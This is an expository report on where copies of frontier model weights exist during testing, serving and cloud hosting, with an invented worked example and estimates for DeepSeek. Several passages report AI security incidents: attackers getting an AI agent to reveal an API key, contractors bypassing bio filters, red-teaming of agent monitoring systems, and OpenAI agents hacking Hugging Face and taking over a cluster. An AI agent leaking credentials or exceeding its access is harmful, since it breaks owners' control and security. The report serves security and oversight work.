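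| Work on the developer's premises and systems | None outside the developer | How the model works internally, how it responds to further training, and how well the developer monitors it |
| Weights delivered to the tester | At least one stored and one loaded copy, at a new site with a new custodian | Anything that the weights can reveal, without the developer seeing the tests |

**A shared API** creates no new copies because the tester's requests go to loaded copies that already serve other users. The tester holds only a key, a password that its programs send with each request. If someone steals the key, the developer can cancel it, which is impossible with stolen weights.

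In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous autonomous abilities. A fault in a researcher's web application had switched off its login check, and the attackers asked an AI agent running in the application to reveal the key. They used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks, according to METR (2026), which then replaced the key.

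The second case involved a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to the model without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which ended the contractors' access because nobody had taken any weights.

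**A dedicated endpoint** is a separate address for the tester's requests. Developers need one for unreleased models, which the shared API does not offer, and for tests with safeguards off. The developer starts one or more loaded copies on its own machines and shuts them down after the test.

Developers can turn off many safeguards without changing the model's weights, because these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that inspect requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. But developers train a "helpful-only" model without the usual refusals, so it has its own weights, and its stored copies need their own entries in the record. Anthropic says it sometimes uses helpful-only models in testing, although the models in its July incidents were not of this kind.

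After those incidents, Anthropic wrote rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the sandbox should by default connect only to the model's API, and the tester should keep the API keys outside the sandbox. The developer keeps the weights, while the tester owns the sandbox.

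The tester must still guard its access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions including a private network, an internal program that checks authorisation for every request, and an animal codename for each unreleased model. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can send it requests or see its answers. METR's four categories of sensitive data cover keys to unreleased models and to models without safeguards, but not weights. This suggests that METR does not normally hold the weights of the closed models it tests.

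**Work on the developer's premises and systems** allows tests that exchanging text with the model does not, such as fine-tuning and interpretability research. Fine-tuning can show whether a little more training would remove a model's refusals or bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Thiergart and colleagues list both among the activities that need direct access to the weights, and would confine them to weight enclaves.

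The tester can run either kind of test without holding the weights if the developer runs the tester's code next to them. The draft standard would require all code to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before running in an enclave. That would work for a tester who arrives with a fixed set of experiments, but it would slow down an interpretability researcher who rewrites the code several times a day.

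Fine-tuning is easier to offer remotely. The tester sends training examples, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the tester queries the resulting model through an endpoint. Each experiment leaves either an adapter or a complete new set of weights in the developer's storage, so the agreement with the tester should state when the developer will delete these files.

**Delivery of the weights** gives the tester the most freedom and changes the map the most. The tester becomes a custodian, and its data centre becomes a site. If the tester rents machines from a cloud provider, that provider may be another custodian. Renting is likely for a large model, because few testing organisations own enough hardware. The invented model's 2 TB of weights would fill 25 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, and its calculations would need more.

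Delivery has two advantages that the other arrangements lack. The first is that the tester can keep its questions secret. A government weapons laboratory may not want a company to see its questions, because they could reveal what the laboratory knows.

Second, the tester can check which model it has. A short program can calculate a fingerprint from the weight files, and any change to the files changes the fingerprint. If the developer later publishes the fingerprint of the model it released, the tester can compare it with the fingerprint of its own copy. This works only if both sets of files are in the same format, because an 8-bit serving build has a different fingerprint from the 16-bit weights it came from. A tester with only an API must trust the developer's word that the model behind it is the one users will get.

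Testing a model in a classified setting will usually require delivering a separate copy of its weights to the classified network. Such a network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so a tester inside it cannot call the developer's public API. The machines running the model might belong to the government or to a cloud provider with the necessary clearance. In either case, the developer's staff may not be allowed to inspect the copy.

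### What testers receive today

Most of the outside testing that companies and testers have described relies on remote access. In October 2023, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models beyond itself and Microsoft, and that other organisations used its most capable models through an API. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before release. The agreement as described provided only for "access". Feiner's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*, could easily mislead someone who is mapping copies, because "sharing" a model can mean either sending the weights or only issuing an access key.

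The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 with its cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic has not said where the model ran. Its rules are written for testers who connect through an API, so the institute probably used a dedicated endpoint, but an auditor should confirm this.

METR's record is the most detailed. It published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's *Featured Research* describes what the organisation has received from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as "access and tokens", meaning permission to use the models for free.

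Some outside reviews involve no access to a model and so add no copies of it. Reviewers can still learn a lot from documents and interviews with staff. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version and other internal materials. In a wider assessment in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

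Outside staff have also begun to test developers' internal systems. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both times, the testers found new vulnerabilities.

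These exercises were temporary, but developers have since promised longer-term arrangements. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a longer period, so the developer adds a person to its access lists and doesn't need to put a copy anywhere else. How much evaluators learn will depend on terms the pledges alone don't settle, such as whether they may see the weights or choose what to investigate.

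### The argument over deeper access

Testers have wanted more than an API for years. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the group that later became METR examined the model and concluded that its own work was not enough. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the group as saying that a reliable judgement of the model's dangerous abilities would need experiments on the final version and fine-tuning done by the group itself. Later training can add abilities that tests of an earlier version miss, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the model has but does not otherwise show.

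Testers also worry about who decides what they may examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study the Hugging Face attack but limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July. The reviewers would have needed logs and transcripts to study the takeover, because a copy of the weights contains no record of what the model did on a particular day.

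Developers fear that every extra copy gives thieves another target. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the weights file. By August 2026 Anthropic had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Giving the weights to several testers would undo part of that work.

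METR's experience gives this fear some support. In May 2026 it learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database that contained some confidential model outputs, although it believes the attackers did not get them. It has since hired a head of security and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. Those are sensible steps for an organisation that holds keys and transcripts. However, the draft SL5 Standard describes attackers equivalent to 1,000 skilled people with budgets of up to $1 billion, and no small testing organisation could be expected to keep weights safe from them.

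Testers and developers disagree less than they appear to, because most deeper tests do not require a copy outside the developer. Testers can fine-tune a model through an endpoint and do interpretability research on the developer's systems. They also need logs and internal documents, but these contain no weights. Delivery is hardest to replace when the tester must hide its questions from the developer or has good reason to doubt that the developer is showing it the right model. A tester that requests the weights should therefore be able to say which test requires delivery, and the developer should ask before agreeing to send them.

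Whether outside testers run a model on their own machines or through dedicated endpoints will matter more if governments make outside testing compulsory. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's June 2026 call for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research. The developer would have at least four new custodians if a different organisation tested each area on its own machines, but none if all four used dedicated endpoints.

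### The invented model during testing

The developer of the invented model runs its tests on three clusters at the training site. Each cluster keeps one stored copy so it can restart without fetching 2 TB over the network. It also runs two loaded copies so different teams can test at the same time. The developer also delivers the weights to one government tester, which keeps one stored copy and runs one loaded copy on machines in its own building. All these copies use the 16-bit weights because engineers have not yet made the serving build.

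| Invented model | Stored copies | Loaded copies | New sites | New custodians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three internal test clusters | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One government tester | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for testing | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Including the 169 stored copies left from training, there are now 173 stored copies and 7 loaded ones, at three sites under two custodians. Shutting down the test machines will remove the loaded copies, but the four stored copies made for testing will remain until someone deletes them. The record should list an end date for each of the four, and the government tester should agree to its date before the weights leave the developer.

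If the government tester accepted a dedicated endpoint instead, its loaded copy would run on the developer's machines and the tester would need no stored copy. The number of testing copies would fall only from 11 to 10, but the developer would avoid the third site and the second custodian.

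## Copies made to serve users, and how to estimate their number

A released model needs enough loaded copies to serve all its users at the busiest time of day. For a popular model, this can take hundreds or thousands of copies, far more than remain from training and testing. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that weights keep changing during training and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Serving machines hold the same finished weights for long periods, often in data centres owned by other companies.

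### From the final checkpoint to the accelerators

Engineers convert the 16-bit weights from the final checkpoint into a serving build for each kind of hardware. One model can therefore have several builds, and anyone can look up those of open models. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, mentions an 8-bit version from DeepSeek and a 4-bit version that NVIDIA made for its Blackwell chips. The 4-bit version needs fewer chips. AMD offers a 4-bit version in another format, based on DeepSeek's later update of the model. Chip makers could make these versions because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The developer of a closed model has to make such builds itself or let the chip maker's engineers work with the weights.

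Some builds also depend on how many accelerators will share the model. ServerlessLLM, a system for starting models quickly, needs the weights in its own format for each way of splitting them, according to *InstantInfer* (2026). A developer that splits a model across four accelerators in one place and eight in another would then store two builds at the same precision.

*FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar build for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The model's ordinary files take up 805 GB. The build puts 217 GB on each of four accelerators, or 868 GB in all. It is larger because some layers are copied to all four accelerators and because the layout favours fast calculation over compact storage. Two builds of the same model can therefore differ in size even at the same precision.

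Engineers next copy the builds to an object store in each region that will serve the model, so that machines there don't have to fetch a terabyte from another continent whenever they start. Object stores usually protect a file against disk failures by keeping duplicates or spare pieces of it on other disks, sometimes in other buildings. Mappers can count the file and its duplicates or spare pieces as one stored copy per region, because the developer creates and deletes them all with a single command, but the entry should name every building that holds them.

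The serving machines then download the build and cache it on their local disks or in main memory. Huawei's cloud service loads weights into main memory before they are needed. This and other preparations let it expand to 64 instances of a model within seconds, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

When a copy starts, the machine loads the weights from main memory into its accelerators, where they remain until the service stops. They may also remain in main memory if nothing else needs the space. One machine can therefore hold three complete sets of weights, on its disk, in its main memory and in its accelerators.

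Starting a copy also exposes the weights as they cross the connection between a machine's processor and its accelerator. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network exactly from the traffic on this connection. The attacker needs physical access to the server or its wiring. Every restart sends the whole model over the connection again, so a fleet that restarts often gives such an attacker more opportunities.

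### Why one model needs so many copies

The number of copies varies mainly with traffic. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) explains that too many copies waste expensive accelerators and too few leave users in a queue. Demand changes by the hour, so many providers use autoscaling, in which software starts and stops copies to match it.

Autoscaling works less well for large models than for ordinary websites because a new copy takes so long to start. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (Liu and Hu, 2026) puts the delay at two to ten minutes, by which time a sudden rise in demand may already have caused long waits. In the paper's simulations, software that reacted only to the current number of requests ran 2.1 copies on average, and 53 per cent of requests waited more than two seconds for the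 first word. Software that forecast demand and added a safety margin cut that share to 0.5 per cent, but it ran 9.5 copies on average. Much of the improvement came from measuring the work in tokens instead of requests, and most of the rest came from starting copies before they were needed.

Work that can wait needs fewer copies. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) describes a production system that queues requests when its machines are busy. Without a queue, one of its services would have needed 25 H100s, a type of NVIDIA accelerator, to handle its average load. To keep up with the sharpest one-hour rise, it would have needed at least 74 more H100s than in the hour before. A developer that sells overnight processing at a discount can therefore handle a lot of traffic without adding copies, whereas a voice assistant needs those copies ready.

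Another service on the same system grew from about 154 replicas to 302 in a little over three weeks. It ran on a shared pool of machines, and over 16 days the pool took machines back from it 4,163 times, or about 260 times a day. Each time, a loaded copy disappeared, and often another probably started elsewhere. Over a month, the weights may pass through many more machines than the fleet uses at once, so an auditor should ask which machines have held a copy as well as how many hold one now.

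Companies keep extra copies in different regions because users get faster replies from a nearby data centre, and because some laws and contracts require personal data to stay within a country or group of countries. If the only reason is speed, a region with spare machines at night can serve users in one where it is midday, but if the data can't leave, each region needs enough copies for its own busiest hour.

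Using several kinds of hardware has a similar effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which gives it the capacity and geographic spread to serve users worldwide. Each platform needs its own optimisations, so Anthropic probably keeps at least three builds of any model that runs on all three.

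A fleet can also have separate pools of machines for different kinds of request. In August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic sent some ordinary requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers being prepared for requests of up to 1 million tokens. The misrouted share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, and the affected users got worse answers. The two pools were evidently not interchangeable, so each needed its own spare copies.

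Old and new versions also run side by side during a rollout. Anthropic first deploys changes to small "canary" groups to limit the damage if something is wrong. It deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September 2025 but did not finish the rollout on Amazon's cloud service until 18 September. That fix changed no weights, but a new model could take as long to reach every platform. Engineers also tend to keep the previous build cached so they can go back to it quickly. This can double the number of cached copies but hardly changes the number of loaded ones.

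An older model may stay in service long after its replacement is rolled out. In late August 2025, Anthropic was serving Opus 3, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 to users at the same time. Each model has its own weights, so the copies of each need to be counted separately.

### Passing weights from machine to machine

A machine already running the model can send the weights directly from its accelerators to those of a new machine, so the new copy doesn't have to be loaded from storage. *ElasticMoE* (2025) reports that this transfer is typically ten times as fast as reading from disk. The weights skip the new machine's main memory, so the transfer leaves no cached copy there.

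Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on racks in which 72 accelerators share a very fast network. One machine with four accelerators held DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to eight others needed a copy. If all eight read from the first machine, each gets about an eighth of its connection speed. They therefore arranged the machines in a chain, where each one passes data to the next while still receiving the rest. All eight had the weights in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for an existing method that sets up and fills each machine in turn.

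At that speed, the weights could spread from one running copy to a full rack before anyone noticed, and the object store would log at most one download. As with the transfers in reinforcement learning, the developer should take its count from the software that controls the transfers.

Counting the programs that serve the model can instead overestimate the number of copies. *ElasticMoE* also describes a way for two programs on the same accelerator to share one set of weights, so that a new configuration can take over without interrupting the service. For a short time, two programs are running but only one copy of the weights is loaded.

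It is less clear how many spare copies a developer can give up when weights move faster. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) found that loading weights took only 5 to 11 per cent of a new copy's startup time, and that compiling the model's code took longest. Zhu and colleagues measured loading times of 45 to 67 seconds for the 1.6-trillion-parameter model with standard methods, even when the weights were already in main memory. Loading's share of startup time depends on the model and the software. If the other steps still take minutes, the developer will need its spare copies however fast the weights arrive.

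### How to estimate the number

The number of loaded copies follows from the busiest moment and the speed of one copy:

loaded copies = peak demand ÷ throughput of one copy, rounded up, + spare copies

Demand and throughput should both be measured in tokens per second, because a request may be ten words long or as long as a book. The calculation also has to cover both stages of answering a request. During prefill, the model reads the request and can process many tokens at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, which is much slower. If every copy does both, the developer needs enough copies for whichever stage requires more.

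In Liu and Hu's simulation, for example, 15 requests arrived each second at the peak, with an average of 622 tokens to read and 244 to write. One copy of the small model they simulated could read 8,000 tokens a second or write 500.

| Stage | Peak demand (tokens per second) | Throughput of one copy | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading requests | 9,330 | 8,000 | 2 |
| Writing answers | 3,660 | 500 | 8 |

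The estimate is therefore eight copies before any spares. Liu and Hu also found, with hindsight, that eight was the best fixed number, leaving only 0.18 per cent of requests waiting too long. The forecasting software used 1.5 more copies on average because it had to predict demand.

Many large services now run the two stages on different machines, so an estimate has to add together the copies used for each. *SLO-Aware Compute Resource Allocation for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) gives an example with a later DeepSeek model. A reading unit could handle about 25,000 tokens a second and a writing unit about 1,700. To meet demand, the service needed three reading units and four writing units, or seven loaded copies.

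Stored copies are easier to estimate, because they equal the number of regional stores multiplied by the number of builds in each. The number of cached copies depends on what each machine keeps. If each loaded copy runs on its own machine, and that machine caches the build once, there are as many cached copies as loaded ones. If a copy is split across ten machines, they hold one cached copy in total if each caches only its own tenth, or ten if each caches the whole build. Idle machines that hold the weights ready for a surge in demand add cached copies without adding loaded ones.

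### Applying the estimate to DeepSeek

In early 2025, DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of its service, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. The account covers 24 hours of traffic on 27 and 28 February for V3 and R1, two models with the same design. DeepSeek publishes the weights of both, so these copies don't need guarding, but the numbers illustrate what the method can do.

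The service used 278 machines at its peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight NVIDIA H800 accelerators. The average agrees with the cost of $87,072 a day that Baptista reported for Reuters. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per accelerator per hour, that amount pays for 1,814 accelerators, or 226.75 machines.

DeepSeek put the two stages on separate groups of machines. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the same arrangement, with 4 machines in each reading unit and 18 in each writing unit. Counting experts shows whether a unit holds a complete copy. Experts are blocks of weights within each layer, and the model uses only 8 of a layer's 256 main experts for any one token. A reading unit has 32 accelerators, each holding 9 of a layer's experts, and a writing unit has 144 accelerators, each holding 2. Both total 288, which is the full 256 plus 32 duplicates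 of busy experts, so each unit holds one complete copy.

There would have been 15 copies if all 278 machines had been in writing units, and 69 if all had been in reading units. The service needed both kinds of unit, so the true number was between the two.

We can estimate the average number of machines in use from the traffic figures. Over the day, the models read 608 billion tokens, or about 7.04 million a second. Each machine read about 73,700 a second, so reading took an average of 95.5 machines. The models also wrote 168 billion tokens, or about 1.94 million a second. Each machine wrote about 14,800 a second, so writing took an average of 131.4 machines. The total is 226.9 machines, almost exactly the average DeepSeek reported.

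That makes about 24 units for reading and 7 for writing, each holding one copy, or 31 copies on average. If the mix was the same at the peak, there were 29 reading units and 9 writing units, which use exactly 278 machines and hold 38 copies. The mix may have shifted during the day, so 38 is an estimate. It also covers both models, and DeepSeek did not say how the machines were divided between them.

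| Assumption about the 278 machines | Loaded copies of V3 and R1 together |
|---|---|
| Every copy uses as few machines as can hold it | 139 |
| All machines are in 4-machine reading units | 69 |
| The mix at the peak matches the day's traffic | 38 |
| All machines are in 18-machine writing units | 15 |

The first row shows how much spreading a model over many machines lowers the number of copies. At 8 bits per parameter, either model takes up about 671 GB. A machine with eight 80 GB accelerators has 640 GB, so two machines would be enough. DeepSeek used far more machines because each expert handles only a small share of the tokens. The accelerators work efficiently only when many users' requests reach the same expert together, and a large unit collects requests from more users.

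Spreading a model over many machines can also reduce the number of copies by raising speed. The vLLM project reported that improving its software for spreading such models raised throughput per accelerator from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens a second. The same traffic would then need about a third fewer accelerators, and so fewer copies of a given size.

A copy spread across many machines also exposes less to an intruder who controls only one of them. In a DeepSeek writing unit, each machine has 16 of the 288 experts in a layer, or one eighteenth. This protection disappears if the machine also caches the full build on its disk. DeepSeek's account does not cover caching. If each of the 278 machines cached the full builds of both models, there would be 556 cached copies, almost 15 times the estimated number of loaded ones.

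The number of loaded copies depends on the time of day too. DeepSeek moves machines from serving to research and training at night, as The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* also reports. An inspection at 4 a.m. would therefore find fewer loaded copies than one at noon, though some machines that had just switched to research might still have the serving build on their disks.

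Some later systems spread each copy over more chips, and others over fewer. Huawei describes a deployment of the same DeepSeek models that uses all 384 chips in a 48-server cluster. Each chip consists of two processors, and the deployment uses 288 of the 768 processors for experts and 480 for attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another. Neither group can run the model alone. Since 288 is again the full set of experts plus 32 duplicates, the cluster probably holds just one copy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters but fits on the four newer accelerators of a single machine, so a full rack of 72 could hold 18 copies. A fleet of 2,224 such accelerators, the same number as in DeepSeek's 278 machines, could hold 556.

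### Closed models

No developer of a closed frontier model has published figures as complete as DeepSeek's. According to a footnote in Anthropic's post-mortem, its models are too large for single chips and run across "tens of chips or more". Dividing the number of chips in a fleet by the number each copy needs gives a rough range for the number of copies. If a developer used a hypothetical 100,000 chips to serve one model, it would have 5,000 loaded copies at 20 chips each, or 1,000 at 100 chips each. Outsiders seldom know the size of the fleet, because announcements about data centres don't include the number of chips serving a particular model.

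The other inputs are also mostly unknown. Developers seldom publish their peak demand or the speed of one copy, and demand in the busiest hour is hard to infer from a monthly total. The number of builds, the number of regional stores and what the machines cache have almost never been public. An outsider's estimate for a closed model could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A regulator with the power to ask questions could make a much better estimate from six numbers for each region: peak tokens read per second and written per second, the throughput of one copy at each of these two stages, the share of spare capacity, and the number of complete builds that each machine caches.

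The developer has little need to estimate its loaded copies, since its scheduling software can list them, but the estimate is still worth making as a check. If the list has 900 copies and the traffic requires 200, the developer should find out what the other 700 are for.

### The invented model in service

The developer of the invented model converts its weights to the 8-bit, 1 TB serving build and releases the model in five regions, where it runs the machines itself. The conversion program writes the build directly to the five regional stores and leaves no copy of it at the training site. Each region counts as one site, and none uses a building that already holds a copy.

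At peak load, each region must generate 800,000 tokens a second. One copy fits on one machine and generates 5,000 a second while also processing input tokens, so each region needs 160 copies. The developer adds a quarter as spare capacity, bringing each region to 200. Each machine also keeps the build on its local disk.

The regions are busiest at different hours, so the worldwide peak is 3 million tokens a second, not 4 million. An outsider who knew only the worldwide figure would estimate 750 loaded copies, when there are 1,000.

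The seven loaded copies used for testing are gone by release day.

| Invented model | Stored copies | Cached copies | Loaded copies | Sites | Custodians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from training and testing | 173 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Added by the five regions | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Total at release | 178 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 2 |
| Total after traffic doubles | 178 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 2 |

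If traffic doubles and the developer puts more machines in the same buildings, there are 2,000 more copies but no new sites or custodians, so the risk of theft probably rises much less than the number of copies.

An update can add nearly as many copies without any growth in traffic. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model, replaces the loaded copies one by one and keeps the previous version in case something goes wrong. There are still about 1,000 loaded copies, but the regions now have 10 stored copies and 2,000 cached ones. If nobody deletes the previous version, each update leaves behind 1,005 copies of a model almost as good as the current one.

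If a sixth region took over traffic from the other five and they shut down the machines they no longer needed, the total would rise by only about one stored copy. But the developer would have a ninth site, which could easily add more risk than 2,000 copies in places it already protects.

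## Copies held by cloud providers, governments and customers

The invented developer has so far served every user from machines it runs itself. Real developers often rely on other companies too, because cloud providers own many accelerators and already have contracts with the businesses that developers want as customers. Amazon's and Google's clouds brought in 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*. Each such partner may hold copies that the developer cannot list, inspect or delete without the partner's help.

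### Four arrangements

A developer can rent machines and run the model on them itself, or deliver the weights to a cloud provider, which sells the model as its own service. A government or company can run the model in a facility cut off from outside networks. A partner can also receive the weights to adapt them, for example by fine-tuning the model for its own products.

The table shows who usually controls what. It is a judgement about typical practice, and a contract can change any entry.

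| Arrangement | Machines | Decryption keys | Logs | Deletion | What the developer can still see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rents machines | Provider | Developer, often through the provider's key service | Developer for its software, provider for hardware and buildings | Developer gives the command, provider wipes the disks | Nearly everything except the hardware and the people near it |
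| Provider runs the model as a service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | Usage totals, and any reports the contract requires |
| Isolated facility | Facility's operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Whatever the operator may and will report |
| Partner adapts the weights | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner, including for adapted versions | Whatever the contract requires |

A provider that only rents out machines is still a custodian, because its staff can access the hardware. The developer can use its own software to list its copies on those machines, but in the other three arrangements the developer depends on someone else's list.

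Ordinary business customers are missing from the table because they receive no weights. To use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, a customer first creates a "deployment", which Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes as a model instance that the customer calls through the API. The customer gets a name, an address and a key, though words like "deployment" and "instance" can suggest a separate copy of the model. Many customers' deployments can share the same loaded copies, so the number of deployments doesn't show how many copies exist.

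### Who holds OpenAI's models

OpenAI's 2023 statement that only Microsoft received its proprietary weights is out of date. Microsoft's Azure cloud was OpenAI's only data-centre provider until January 2025, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). By July 2025, OpenAI had also turned to Google, Oracle and CoreWeave for capacity. TechRadar's *OpenAI to move to Google Cloud infrastructure to boost ChatGPT computing power* reports that OpenAI was to use Google's machines in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway. In February 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

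Those deals gave OpenAI more machines to run its own software on, but for a long time only Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Under an agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October, Azure kept the exclusive right to offer the models through an API, except to US national security customers, whom OpenAI could serve on any cloud. An amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April ended the exclusivity for all other customers.

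Amazon began offering OpenAI's models the next day, as a limited preview on Bedrock, its service for AI models. By 8 September it had named seven (Amazon, 2026): GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, three versions of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. In October, Google began offering GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to selected business customers in a private preview, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). These models run on dedicated Google infrastructure, and all requests pass through an isolated gateway, according to Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026).

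At least three outside companies now run OpenAI's proprietary models, up from one in 2023. Oracle and CoreWeave may also hold copies, depending on what OpenAI runs on their machines. None of these announcements includes the number of copies or how the weights reached the provider. That a provider holds the weights is an inference from the fact that a model must be loaded onto a company's machines to run on them.

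GPT-5.6 Cyber should have its own entry in any record. Amazon describes it as a purpose-trained cybersecurity model, open only to eligible customers, so it probably has its own weights, which a thief might prefer to the ordinary model's. Amazon launched it together with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol whose safeguards are adjusted for defensive security work, and that version may not need new weights.

### What a cloud listing reveals

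A cloud provider that lists a model in its catalogue does not necessarily hold a copy of it. Anthropic's models, for example, have similar listings with very different arrangements behind them.

| Claude service | Who operates it | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, Amazon's cloud business | AWS |
| Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google Cloud |
| Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
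| Microsoft Foundry, "hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Azure |
| Microsoft Foundry, "hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's own infrastructure |

In the last case, Microsoft handles billing and login, but requests go to machines that Anthropic runs. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* explains that this was the only option during the preview, and that the version on Azure came later. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure so far. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which include its most capable, are in the same catalogue but run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who counted every Claude model in Foundry as a copy at Microsoft would be wrong about the most capable ones. Anthropic aims to offer the same models both ways eventually, so Microsoft could come to hold more models while the catalogue stays the same. "Anthropic's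 infrastructure" may also include rented machines, and the map should name their owner.

Bedrock most clearly separates developers from the copies of their own models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each AWS region where Bedrock operates has one "Model Deployment Account" per model provider, which is an isolated area of the cloud with its own permissions. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy", or full duplicate, of the developer's inference and training software in them. AWS mentions only software, but the service could not answer requests without the weights, so they are presumably copied into the same accounts.

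The developer cannot access those accounts, Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. This protects customers, who may not want an AI company to read their documents. It also means that Anthropic or OpenAI cannot count the copies in a Bedrock region themselves. They can ask AWS for the number or require regular reports by contract, but they must rely on AWS's answer.

The file a developer originally delivers to a cloud provider is easy to overlook when counting copies. Older AWS documentation, quoted in AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, described each developer uploading its models to an "escrow account". If such an account still exists and nobody empties it after the deep copy, each model has at least one more stored copy than a count of regions would show. Developers should ask what happens to the delivered file.

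Amazon says that GPT-5.6 runs on Bedrock with "zero operator access at the chip", enforced by hardware. If this covers the weights as well as customers' data, it would reduce the number of Amazon staff who could take a loaded copy. It would not protect the stored copy in the same region. Google plans to add similar protection, which it calls Confidential Compute, for OpenAI's models.

The two ways of running Claude on Google Cloud can create separate sets of copies. *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month* (Morange) dates the general release of the Anthropic-managed option to October 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* confirms that inference for that option also runs on Google's cloud. Google is then the custodian of both sets, since it controls the hardware. Anthropic can count and delete the copies in the set it manages, but has to ask Google about the other set.

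#### Logs

A developer that cannot see the prompts also finds it harder to notice misuse, such as someone sending thousands of requests to distil the model. This problem became public when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At first, customers who wanted the model on Bedrock had to let Amazon share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days, according to an early version of AWS's *Data retention*. AWS has since stopped sharing this text and now keeps it within its own systems for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

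The change left the weights where they were but moved monitoring from the developer to AWS. AWS's reviewers may be just as careful, but they see only AWS's customers, so an attacker who spread requests across three clouds would look like a smaller customer on each. Anthropic keeps more visibility into customers' use in Foundry. Even when Claude runs on Azure, Anthropic operates the service, reviews content that its safety systems flag, and stores the safety classifiers' scores on its own systems outside Azure.

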